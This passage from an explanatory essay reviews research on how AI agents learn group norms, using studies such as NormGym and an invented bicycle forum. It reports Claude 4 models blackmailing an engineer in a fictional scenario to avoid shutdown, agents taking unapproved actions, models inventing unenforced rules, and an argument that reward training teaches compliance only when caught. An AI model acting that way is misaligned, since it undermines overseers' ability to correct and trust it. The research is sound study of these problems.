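The modules' written guesses also confuse norms with habits. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module's description of the rule included the bolt but also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", all of which were only habits. In another run, the norm was to include a star symbol, but the Contrastive module gave "velmish" as the rule.

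The comparison of rates is weaker evidence of over-imitation than it looks, because a message counts as over-imitation if it contains any of the habits. Suppose a module follows the norm in 60% of messages and copies each of three habits in 30%, independently. It follows the norm twice as often as it copies any one habit, but the share of messages with at least one habit is still higher, at 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Some habits also appear by accident, since a model can easily write "on the other side" without copying anyone. It would be fairer to score each habit separately and subtract how often the newcomer uses that habit in a community without it.

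Direct Edit is also a poor test of whether a model can be selective. Its instruction was to make the message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", and habits are among those patterns, so a model that copied everything was following its instructions. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules are better evidence, because their prompts asked for a hidden norm and included the newcomer's own messages for comparison. They copied somewhat fewer habits than Infer + Edit did, but still many.

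A newcomer that copies every feature also never learns which ones it could drop. Its messages contain the lightning bolt, so it always gets an answer, and it never sees that it would get one without the star. To find out, it would have to leave something out on purpose. If exactly one of four features is the norm, two messages are enough to identify it. The newcomer first sends a message with two of the features, and whether it gets an answer narrows the candidates to two. It then sends a message with only one of those. The modules' prompts didn't suggest experimenting like this.

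### When copying uses up the words

Wynn and colleagues capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, so that copying those habits would use up much of the limit. The habits included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, laying out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, and beginning with a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z. At eight words a line, a sonnet takes 112 words, more than half the limit. The newcomer and the modules were both told about the cap.

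A selective learner would have dropped the sonnets and kept the norm. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models had been imitating indiscriminately all along.

That may be right, but the fall could have other causes. The cap alone could have lowered compliance, since a model shortening its answer to fit may also drop the check mark. The long habits could also have lowered compliance even if the newcomer didn't copy them, because a check mark is harder to notice in a transcript full of sonnets. Because performance fell most where copying had been most common, Wynn and colleagues infer that the copying continued. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's messages would be a more direct test.

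The published prompt for the newcomer includes an instruction to write fewer than 200 words, and it isn't tied to the costly test. If the same instruction was in every experiment, the cap was hardly new, and the long habits are the more likely cause. Running the test with and without the cap, and with and without the long habits, would separate their effects.

All 48 norms are also features of wording. In this community, the norm and the habits are all part of the voice, but only the norm is enforced. This makes the community a demanding test of whether a model can tell the norm from the habits, but it doesn't test decisions such as whether to let someone ride a bike with a cracked fork.

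### Norms about where to walk and sit

The norms in *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concern actions. The newcomer moves around a small grid that represents one of ten places, such as a café or a bank. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a particular door. Five to nine other agents have their own goals and mostly follow a hidden norm. The study shares two authors with *Reading the Room*, so the two are not fully independent.

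The 50 norms are arbitrary and fall into four families:

- Access norms restrict where anyone may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms govern how people move, such as never moving on two turns in a row.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue, which might bend left or zigzag.
- Allocation norms share things out, for instance by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

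An agent can physically break any of these. When it does, a red cross appears beside it for one turn. If the agent is the newcomer, it also loses 20 points, twice the value of a goal. The prompt says that a social norm may apply and explains what the cross means.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its best guess at every step. At least one background agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe breaches. It then uses its final guess in new episodes, three in the same café and three in a different place. In each, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so an agent can't succeed by luck. Joint success means reaching both goals without breaching the norm.

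| Who played | Goals reached | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 3% to 50% | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| A planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% | 0% |

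(The goals column is for the café.)

The run in which GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm is the most useful control in either study. Its joint success in the café rose by 46.7 points, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. The gain was largest for queues, where joint success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. A similar control in the debate study would show how many of its low rates come from miscounting.

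Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. All three café episodes for a norm depend on the same final guess, so the results are closer to 50 independent observations than to 150. With 50, the margin of error on 55.3% is about 14 points.

### The human figure

People's joint success rate of 88.0% counts only the best attempt observed for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which gives four attempts per norm. The best attempt succeeded on 22 norms.

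If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is 88% when p is about 41%. The true average success rate may be higher because some norms are harder than others, but a typical person might do no better than Opus 5. Li and colleagues included the human figure to check that people could solve the tasks. It is enough for that, but it can't show that people are better at this than models.

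### Learning from one's own mistakes

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how close each written guess came to the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm. Guesses improved most after a model broke the norm itself, less after someone else did, and hardly at all after the model watched others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

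In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group, while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. It dropped this belief only when it received a penalty itself.

These 173 moves are much better evidence than the absence of an act. Every breach in NormGym brings a cross, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. Real communities punish less reliably. If moderators act on only one breach in ten, as Reddit's did for some norms, the chance of seeing no reaction to a real norm falls below 5% only after 29 unpunished acts.

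The way the prompts presented breaches may partly explain the difference between a model's own breaches and those of other agents. The prompt text stated when the newcomer had received a cross, and the newcomer's memory kept up to five of its earlier breaches for the rest of the episode. Crosses on other agents appeared only in the picture, for one turn, and the memory recorded where those agents had been but not whether they had been penalised. A model might learn more from others if it had the same written record of their breaches.

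### What training improved

Li and colleagues also tried to train normative competence into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, its joint success on those 17 was 0%. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm worked best, raising joint success to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes).

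The model improved at the task it was trained on, judging whether an action broke a norm. Its accuracy on held-out norms rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, where guessing would give 50%. But during full episodes it still barely changed its guess after watching other agents. It also reached its goals more often (44.1%, up from 23.5%). Joint success requires reaching those goals, so some of the 13.7% may reflect better navigation rather than a better grasp of norms.

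A penalty doesn't necessarily make a learner more selective either. Li and colleagues trained a system from scratch by trial and error, without a language model. When breaches and collisions weren't penalized, it reached all its goals in the café. With penalties, it reached only 10.7% of them and spent 55% of its steps waiting, while its joint success barely changed, from 6.7% to 8.0%. This learner is very different from the ones in the debate, but it also gave up much of its task when mistakes were penalized, and copying wasn't the cause.

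### Do models copy or not?

To test for copying, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every episode. They gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, either always leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. They conclude that simple imitation doesn't generally explain the model's success.

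The two studies counted different things, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found. In the debate, a newcomer over-imitates if it adds any unnecessary habit, even when it also follows the norm. In NormGym, a newcomer could copy a habit and keep a perfect score. Pausing after every step would slow it down, but it had 100 steps to reach its goals, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have copied some of the pauses without affecting its score. The door habit was easy to resist because Li and colleagues used it with norms about movement, where the newcomer could tell from the task which door to use.

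The models' written guesses suggest that they add rules nobody enforces. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the norm. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends left, then added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Such rules don't lower joint success unless they block the way to a goal.

The choice of norms also favoured the model. It had already solved all eight perfectly, so the evidence for them was presumably clear, and none came from its weakest family, queueing. The two norms on which it got worse both forbade leaving by a certain door. In one of these cases, the model read the other agents' pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way. Some decline would be likely even without a habit, since a few scores usually drop on a retest when norms are chosen for their perfect scores. A model that never mistakes a habit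 for the norm in eight tries could still have an error rate of up to 31%, by the same calculation as for a clean record on cracked forks.

Even with the same measure, the results might differ for several reasons.

GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than any model Wynn and colleagues used in their modules. Evidence from group chats suggests that model strength matters. Jacniacki and Bilski found that the more demonstrations Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before first breaking a hidden norm, the less often they tended to break it afterward (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). Four open-weight models showed no such pattern. In the debate, however, the modules that followed norms better also copied more, so stronger models may get better at noticing patterns before they get better at choosing among them.

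In the debate, norms and habits are both small features of the same text, and a language model's basic training teaches it to continue text in the style it has seen. In NormGym, an agent has to choose each move to reach a goal, and an unnecessary habit may get in the way.

Feedback varies in how precisely it locates a mistake. "No response." indicates to the newcomer that something was wrong with the whole message, while a red cross appears right after one particular move. The kind of sanction also mattered in the group chats, where models apologised or backed down after 80.4% of direct reprimands but only 61.4% of mocking imitations.

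NormGym's prompt includes a hint that a norm may apply. Winiarek and colleagues tested such a hint on eight models. Average success rose from 33.2% to 46.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 47 points, GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 lost about 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, so its gain may be somewhat inflated. A hint can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four modules in the debate also had one.

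The studies counted different things, which probably explains the largest part of their disagreement. How much the other differences contribute is unknown, because the studies differ in all of them at once.

### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would use pairs of communities that look the same and differ only in what they enforce. In one, members include a check mark and a light bulb in every message, and they ignore newcomers who leave out the check mark. In the other, members write in exactly the same way but ignore newcomers who leave out the light bulb. Each feature is then a norm in one community and a mere habit in the other. The score for a feature is

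selectivity = (how often the newcomer uses it where it is enforced) − (how often it uses it where it is only a habit)

A newcomer that copies everything scores 0, however well it follows the norm, and so does one that always uses check marks. A newcomer with perfect normative competence scores 1. With 100 pairs of communities, the margin of error would be at most about 0.14.

The same design works for actions. In one café, the group enforces pausing after every step and happens to leave by the left door. In the other, it enforces leaving by the left door and happens to pause after every step. The newcomer's task must let it choose either door, because otherwise its exit can't show whether it is copying the group.

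Researchers could then change one thing at a time:

| What they change | What it would suggest if selectivity rises |
|---|---|
| Run GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate | Weaker models explain the copying there |
| Tell the newcomer which feature was missing | Vague feedback explains it |
| Use actions instead of wording, with the same model and feedback | Wording is especially easy to copy |
| Tell the newcomer that a norm may apply | It wasn't looking for a norm |

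Researchers should also run every condition with the newcomer agent told the norm outright. This would show how often it fails only because it can't count or navigate well enough to follow the norm.

To test whether the newcomer copies more selectively when copying puts it at a disadvantage, as children apparently do, researchers could deduct a few points for every extra word instead of capping its messages. A newcomer that still opened with a sonnet would lose points, but it would have room left for the check mark.

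## Finding the cause of a gap and deciding what to do

In the invented test, the bicycle forum's agent handled 100 threads that mention a crash, and it followed the norm about injuries in only 30. Its developer could state the norm in the agent's instructions, retrain the model, or keep the agent away from such threads. The right choice depends on why the agent broke the norm in the other 70.

A gap has four likely causes. The model may not have learned the norm, or it may have learned it but fail to detect that it applies. It may detect that it applies, but its default assistant behavior overrides the norm. Or it may correctly describe what the norm requires in the current thread and then do something else.

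### A diagnostic order

An evaluator should test for these causes in order, because she can't tell whether a model overlooked a norm until she knows the model has learned it.

| Possible cause | What she tries | Result that points to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the norm | She shows it two replies to an obvious crash post, alike in voice, and asks which one regulars would object to | It does no better than guessing |
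| It misses that the norm applies | She points out the crash without mentioning the norm | It now keeps the norm |
| Its defaults override the norm | She also lifts the default, for example by saying that a reply needn't answer the question | It keeps the norm only then |
| It keeps the norm in words only | She asks a separate copy what to do in the thread, and varies what the agent gains from a breach | The copy answers correctly, but the agent breaks the norm when that helps it finish |

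Asking the model to choose between replies works better than asking it to list the group's norms, because models often list norms that don't exist, as Li and colleagues found in NormGym. For the same reason, some of the choices should be decoys, on which the group has no norm. For example, the invented forum is split on brand recommendations. If the model claims that regulars would object to one, its right answers about crashes are weaker evidence that it knows the forum's norms.

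An agent's written reasoning can help show whether it missed the norm. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaving agents, scores an agent's actions separately from the awareness shown in its reasoning. In one case, the agent chose an old interface for efficiency and never considered that the choice might be unapproved. When GPT-5.5 and several other models misbehaved, their reasoning showed partial awareness more often than full awareness. This evidence is imperfect because an agent may notice something without writing it down.

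To check for defaults, the evaluator can compare the model with its pretrained version, if she has access to it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well pretrained and post-trained models predict what people do in games. In games with several rounds, where people reward and retaliate, the pretrained version predicted better nearly ten times as often as the post-trained one. In one-shot textbook games, the post-trained versions predicted better. So if the pretrained version continues a crash thread from the forum by asking about injuries and the post-trained version doesn't, post-training is a plausible cause.

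*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It concludes that safety training had consisted mostly of chat without tools, so in an agent's role the models relied on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Changing an agent's name or role is therefore an easy way to test whether its behaviour depends on the character it is playing.

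The last cause is the hardest to establish. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training by reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against other rewards. Their example is an agent that negotiates by email and must not disclose private messages. A person who respects this norm doesn't count closing a deal as a reason to disclose them. Reward training only penalises disclosure, and a big enough deal can outweigh the penalty. Training also applies the penalty only when somebody notices the breach, so it can't favour an agent that always complies over one that complies only when it would be caught.

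Baum and colleagues conclude that no behavioural test can show how a model acts unobserved, because the test is itself an observation. They argue that reward training selects for treating a norm as a penalty to weigh against gains, though they accept that something like a real constraint might form anyway. They do not extend this claim to training on demonstrations. An evaluator can still learn something by varying how much the agent gains from breaking a norm. If the agent breaks it more often as the gain rises, it is acting as if the norm were a penalty of this kind.

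### Diagnosing the forum's agent

Suppose the evaluator shows the forum's model 50 pairs of replies to obvious crash posts, and it picks out the objectionable reply in 47. Ignorance can then explain few of the failures. She reruns the 70 failed threads several times, keeping each change as she adds the next. These results are invented:

| Rerun | Threads fixed |
|---|---|
| No change | 7 |
| With a note that the rider crashed | 28 |
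| Also told that a reply needn't answer the question | 13 |
| Also without the instruction to clear the backlog | 8 |
| Never fixed | 14 |

In the unchanged rerun, about one in ten failing threads passed by chance. At that rate, we would expect about 6 of the 63 threads in the next rerun to pass by chance, 3 or 4 of the 35 in the one after that, and 2 of the 22 in the last, so each change fixed more threads than chance would explain.

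The most common cause is that the agent missed the crash. In the 13 threads, the agent seems to have followed an assistant's habit of answering every question immediately, even when a regular would hold the answer back. For the 8 threads where the agent needed a lighter workload, she gives a separate copy of the agent the same note about the crash and asks it what to do. If the copy says to ask about injuries first, the agent could state the norm but dropped it to finish the job.

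The 14 remaining threads are about as many as the 15 in which the agent broke the norm even with the norm in its instructions. The agent may be bad at returning to threads it has left open, and teaching it about injuries would not fix that. The counts also depend somewhat on the order of the changes, because a thread that either the note or the permission would have fixed counts towards the note.

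### What internal measurements can add

While a model reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that finding one requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language, and that the vector is the difference between two average activations.

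Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed this recipe for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model:

1. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas.
2. Qwen answered each one under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be selfish.
3. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs that differed as intended.
4. They averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one.

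They could then measure how far the activations for a new answer pointed along the vector, or add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model wrote. Prompts that produced more altruistic answers also produced activations further along the vector. In a game about sharing $100, adding three times the vector raised the average gift from $15 to $55.

Measurements like these might warn a developer about changes that are hard to spot in text. *VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers have used persona vectors to monitor shifts in a model's personality during training and to correct them. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the invented forum could check whether recklessness is rising along with bluntness.

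However, Sun and Zhang also found that a change inside the model can affect its words and choices differently. When they added a forgiveness vector, a judge rated the answers as more forgiving in every game, but in several games the choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal, the model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent the other player only about $30.

A vector for a group's voice would be even weaker evidence of a norm. Imagine that activations had only two coordinates, one for the forum's style and one for care about safety. Regulars' posts average (4, 1), and neutral rewrites of them average (0, 0), so the voice vector is (4, 1). To score a reply, multiply its coordinates by the vector's and add the results:

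| Reply about the cracked fork | Coordinates | Score on the voice vector |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, in the forum's voice | (4, 1) | 17 |
| Reckless, in the forum's voice | (4, −1) | 15 |
| Careful, in a help desk's voice | (0, 1) | 1 |

The reckless reply scores nearly as high as the careful one. A better vector would come from pairs of replies in the same voice that make opposite decisions. In this example, that vector is (0, 2), which gives both careful replies a score of 2 and the reckless one −2.

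Even this vector might only track talk about safety. To connect it to the norm, the evaluator would need to show that the vector predicts decisions on new matched cases, and that adding it changes the decision on a cracked fork but not on scratched paint. She should also try several ways of building the vector, since *VSPO* reports that the effects depend on how it is built and which layer of the network is used. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof that steering vectors aren't uniquely identifiable, so a vector that works may not be the one the model uses. Traits may also be easier to detect than to change. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study in which personality directions were good for detecting traits but weaker for steering them.

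Sun and Zhang also found that the vector for the model's own altruism was partly distinct from the vector for how altruistic it expected others to be. A social norm depends on what members expect of one another, so measuring only the model's own tendencies would miss part of the norm. The second vector, though, covers only expectations about what others will do, not about what they think one ought to do.

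For the forum's agent, the most useful internal measurement is probably a simple check for signs of the crash in its activations, using a detector trained on other threads. If the detector finds none, the agent likely missed the crash. If it finds some, the agent may have registered the crash but not used that information.

### Stating the norm and showing its exceptions

If a model doesn't know a norm, the simplest remedy is to tell it, as the control in NormGym did. But a group may have dozens of norms, and a model can easily overlook the one that matters in a long list. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) trains a separate model to write down the norms relevant to each situation, then gives them to an unmodified model that writes the reply. On the SafeWorld benchmark, this beat fine-tuning the replying model by 18.0 percentage points for coverage and 14.1 for faithfulness.

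A step like this could also help when a model has learned a norm but fails to recognize when it applies, because the extra model checks each case for relevant norms. But the extra model can state the wrong norm. On another dataset, training raised the coverage of a very small norm-writing model from 27.6% to 76.9%, but its faithfulness reached only 25.3%. For the forum's agent, an instruction to note any crash or injury before it acts might work nearly as well as adding a model.

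Examples are better than a stated rule when members can't say exactly where the exception begins. The examples should come in pairs that differ in one condition, so the model learns what changes the decision. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model on such pairs. In one pair, for example, the difference could be whether a request had missed its deadline. The model then decided both situations correctly in 98.7% of 150 new pairs, up from 30% before training.

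All of those pairs were synthetic, and the gain did not clearly carry over to rules written by people. On 36 short questions with such rules, accuracy was 50% both before and after the training. This is a small company's report on its own product, and the company hasn't yet tested whether the model depends on the stated rule. Still, it makes sense for a developer who trains on invented crash posts to test on real ones.

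A gap caused by the model's defaults may need a more direct remedy, such as telling the model it may leave a question unanswered. A persona prompt may help, but in van Nuenen's relationship-advice study it closed only part of the gap in how often the model recommended leaving the relationship.

### Training on accepted replies

Few groups can supply thousands of judgements for training. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose using the replies that a community has already accepted. A sentence encoder turns each reply into a point, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. For a new post, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and looks at the replies they received. It then scores a candidate reply x by how closely those replies crowd around it:

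density(x) = (1/150) Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here the xⱼ are the earlier replies, and σ sets how near one must be to a candidate reply to count towards its density. The method treats the candidate with the higher density in each pair as the one the community prefers. It then uses these pairs for direct preference optimisation, a standard training method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred reply.

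Gerard and Volkova first checked the density score against votes in seven Reddit communities. It identified the more upvoted of two replies 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 80% for a model trained on human preferences. The score was most accurate where the votes were most lopsided. Ignoring the context and using a random sample of all replies usually gave worse results.

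They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, for three communities that support people with eating disorders and a Russian-language one that documents conflict. Three language models judged which replies were more relevant and authentic. The table shows how often they preferred the density-trained model:

| Community | Against the original model | Against examples in the prompt | Against fine-tuning on the same text |
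|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is small. The margins of error in the last column are 2 to 3.3 points, so the Reddit result is barely better than even. The paper's text gives 58.8% for the Reddit result, which conflicts with its table. The judges matched the majority of three human experts on about 78% of 200 sampled examples, but the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

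None of this shows that acceptance can distinguish a norm from a popular style. "Authentic" meant matching the community's tone and framing, so a better imitation of its voice would have raised the score by itself. In the test on Reddit votes, the pool of earlier replies included both the more and the less popular ones, so the score measured how typical a reply was. Typical replies tend to get more votes, much as Tran and Ostendorf found for typical style.

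On the invented forum, the method could easily miss the exception for crashes. If only 100 threads report a crash, at least 50 of the 150 nearest threads will be ordinary, even if the encoder groups crashes perfectly. If the encoder groups threads by bicycle part instead, only one or two of the 150 may involve a crash, and the typical reply will be a curt one about the wheel.

Prohibitions raise a different problem. Nobody on the forum looks at a photograph of a cracked fork and calls the fork safe, so a reply that did might fall in a region with no forum replies and score badly, as it should. But a harmless reply that nobody has thought of would also score badly. The replies "ride it" and "don't ride it" might also get similar scores.

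The score also ranks replies when none of them is good. In an example from an eating disorder community, a real member had warned that nobody could guarantee the safety of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own. The method compared two generated replies and gave the higher rank to one that explained the keto diet, which had nothing to do with the question.

Before training on density, a developer could check what it rewards by scoring pairs of replies that differ only in voice and pairs that differ only in the decision. If the score changes with the voice but barely with the decision, training on it will mostly teach style. Adding removed posts and members' corrections to the data would supply some of the missing evidence about breaches.

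### Training on reasons as well as examples

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether examples teach a model more when they come with reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation like those in the test scenarios. This cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

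Training on 3 million tokens of a different dataset, in which the model gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Reaching that rate with examples of the model resisting temptation had taken about 85 million tokens. The advice dataset also generalised better to a broader set of alignment tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

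The reasons may not explain the whole effect. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, and without this step the rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved much besides the reasons. The researchers also used their own company's models and tests, and they taught broad ethical principles rather than one group's customs.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) isolated the effect of the stated reason more cleanly and found little. The study trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, each on a different version of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a pro-America rule. The three models behaved much alike, even after further training that rewarded them for breaking a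 rule.

Each version had only one run of this initial training, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The reasons were also odd. The third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which does little to explain why harm is wrong.

The studies may be compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues varied whether the training replies reasoned through a case, while Khursheed and colleagues varied the justification attached to a rule. Khursheed and colleagues also trained all three of their models on answers that considered the rules while reasoning. Working through cases may therefore matter more than being given a justification for a rule.

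Other evidence is mixed too. Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse. But when *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* applied that experiment's method of training on documents to six models, the effects were small and inconsistent.

Adding reasons for the fork prohibition to the training text seems worth trying, since it takes little effort. The reasons could cover why regulars won't judge a crack from a photograph. They should go in separate documents or advice, because a model that copied a paragraph of reasons into every reply would lose the forum's voice.

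The evaluator should keep her test cases out of training, whatever the method. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve held-out measures of alignment. A developer who did this would lose a useful test and might still have the problem.

### Handing the decision to a member

Baum and colleagues recommend taking the forbidden option away from the agent when no gain should outweigh the norm. On the invented forum, software could send every photograph of a cracked part to a regular and block the agent from replying. It could also remove the agent's permission to close threads that mention a crash.

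If the software catches 98% of fork photographs and the agent wrongly approves 3% of those that still reach it, the overall rate of bad replies falls from 3% to 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%. This assumes the two kinds of error are unrelated, which is optimistic, because the photographs the software misses may also be harder for the agent to judge.

The remedy works only if someone can specify the breach in advance, which is feasible for photographs of forks but not for remarks that go slightly too far. The remedy also takes members' time, so a group may want to reserve it for serious harm. A less demanding measure is to reward an agent less for finishing no matter what and more for reporting honestly that it can't finish. Baum and colleagues expect this to make breaches rarer but not impossible. In the diagnosis, dropping the backlog target fixed 8 threads in a similar way.

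### Whether to close the gap

People disagree about whether a model should follow a group's norms. The best argument in favour is that an agent on a forum uses something that its members built and their norms sustain. Wynn and colleagues point out that agents have begun browsing public forums for other agents' solutions, and that communities usually protect such exchanges by excluding people who don't comply. A visitor who takes the answers but ignores the norms leaves volunteers to deal with the consequences, as matplotlib's maintainers found. On this view, neither the developer nor the model is entitled to decide which of the group's norms count.

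But powerful members can uphold a norm that others haven't agreed to. Gerard and Volkova stress that acceptance reflects who is active and influential, and that organised voting can distort it. They warn against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent, and call their method "an analytical instrument rather than a deployment-ready alignment strategy" unless it has governance, community consent and a means of redress.

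The best argument against conformity is that it can harm the person who receives the reply. Some groups share misinformation or encourage dangerous behaviour, and a model trained on what they accept will do the same. Harmful advice is still bad for someone with an eating disorder, even if it is typical of the forum. Even a harmless norm can be wrong for a particular person. The invented forum's bluntness suits other mechanics, but it may drive off a nervous beginner who never agreed to it.

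Defenders of conformity can reply that a model that sets a group's norms aside falls back on its developer's norms rather than becoming neutral. One such norm is the preference for talking things through that van Nuenen found in relationship advice. Defenders can also let the model refuse to follow norms that risk serious harm while respecting the rest, which fits Gerard and Volkova's suggestion of adding outside constraints. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as serious, and groups won't always agree with the developer.

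Critics also worry about agents that don't disclose what they are. Judges in the Finnish imitation game did no better than chance at telling a model from a person. If people can no longer identify an agent by its voice, its mistakes about norms may be among the few signs left, and fixing them would help the agent pass as a member. It could then gain trust, sway opinions or sell things.

An agent can follow a group's norms without pretending to be a member. It can say that it is a bot, write like a help desk and still refuse to judge a fork from a photograph. If the group expects bots to identify themselves, an agent that doesn't is breaking a norm, however well it follows the others. This is a good reason to fix dangerous decisions before working on the voice, but it won't stop a developer who wants the agent to pass as a member. The training that makes an honest agent considerate would also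 make that developer's agent harder to catch.

An evaluator can't settle this dispute with a test score, but she can report what others need in order to decide:

- The voice score and the norm score for each norm, kept separate.
- Who supports each norm, with regulars, moderators and silent readers counted separately.
- Who gets hurt if the model breaks the norm, and who gets hurt if it follows it. For the fork prohibition, a breach endangers the rider, and compliance costs him a trip to the shop.
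- The likely cause of the gap, the evidence for it and the failures she couldn't explain.
- What each remedy changed, including its effects on other norms and on the voice.
- Whether members know that the agent is a bot, whether they agreed to its presence, and how they can correct or remove it.
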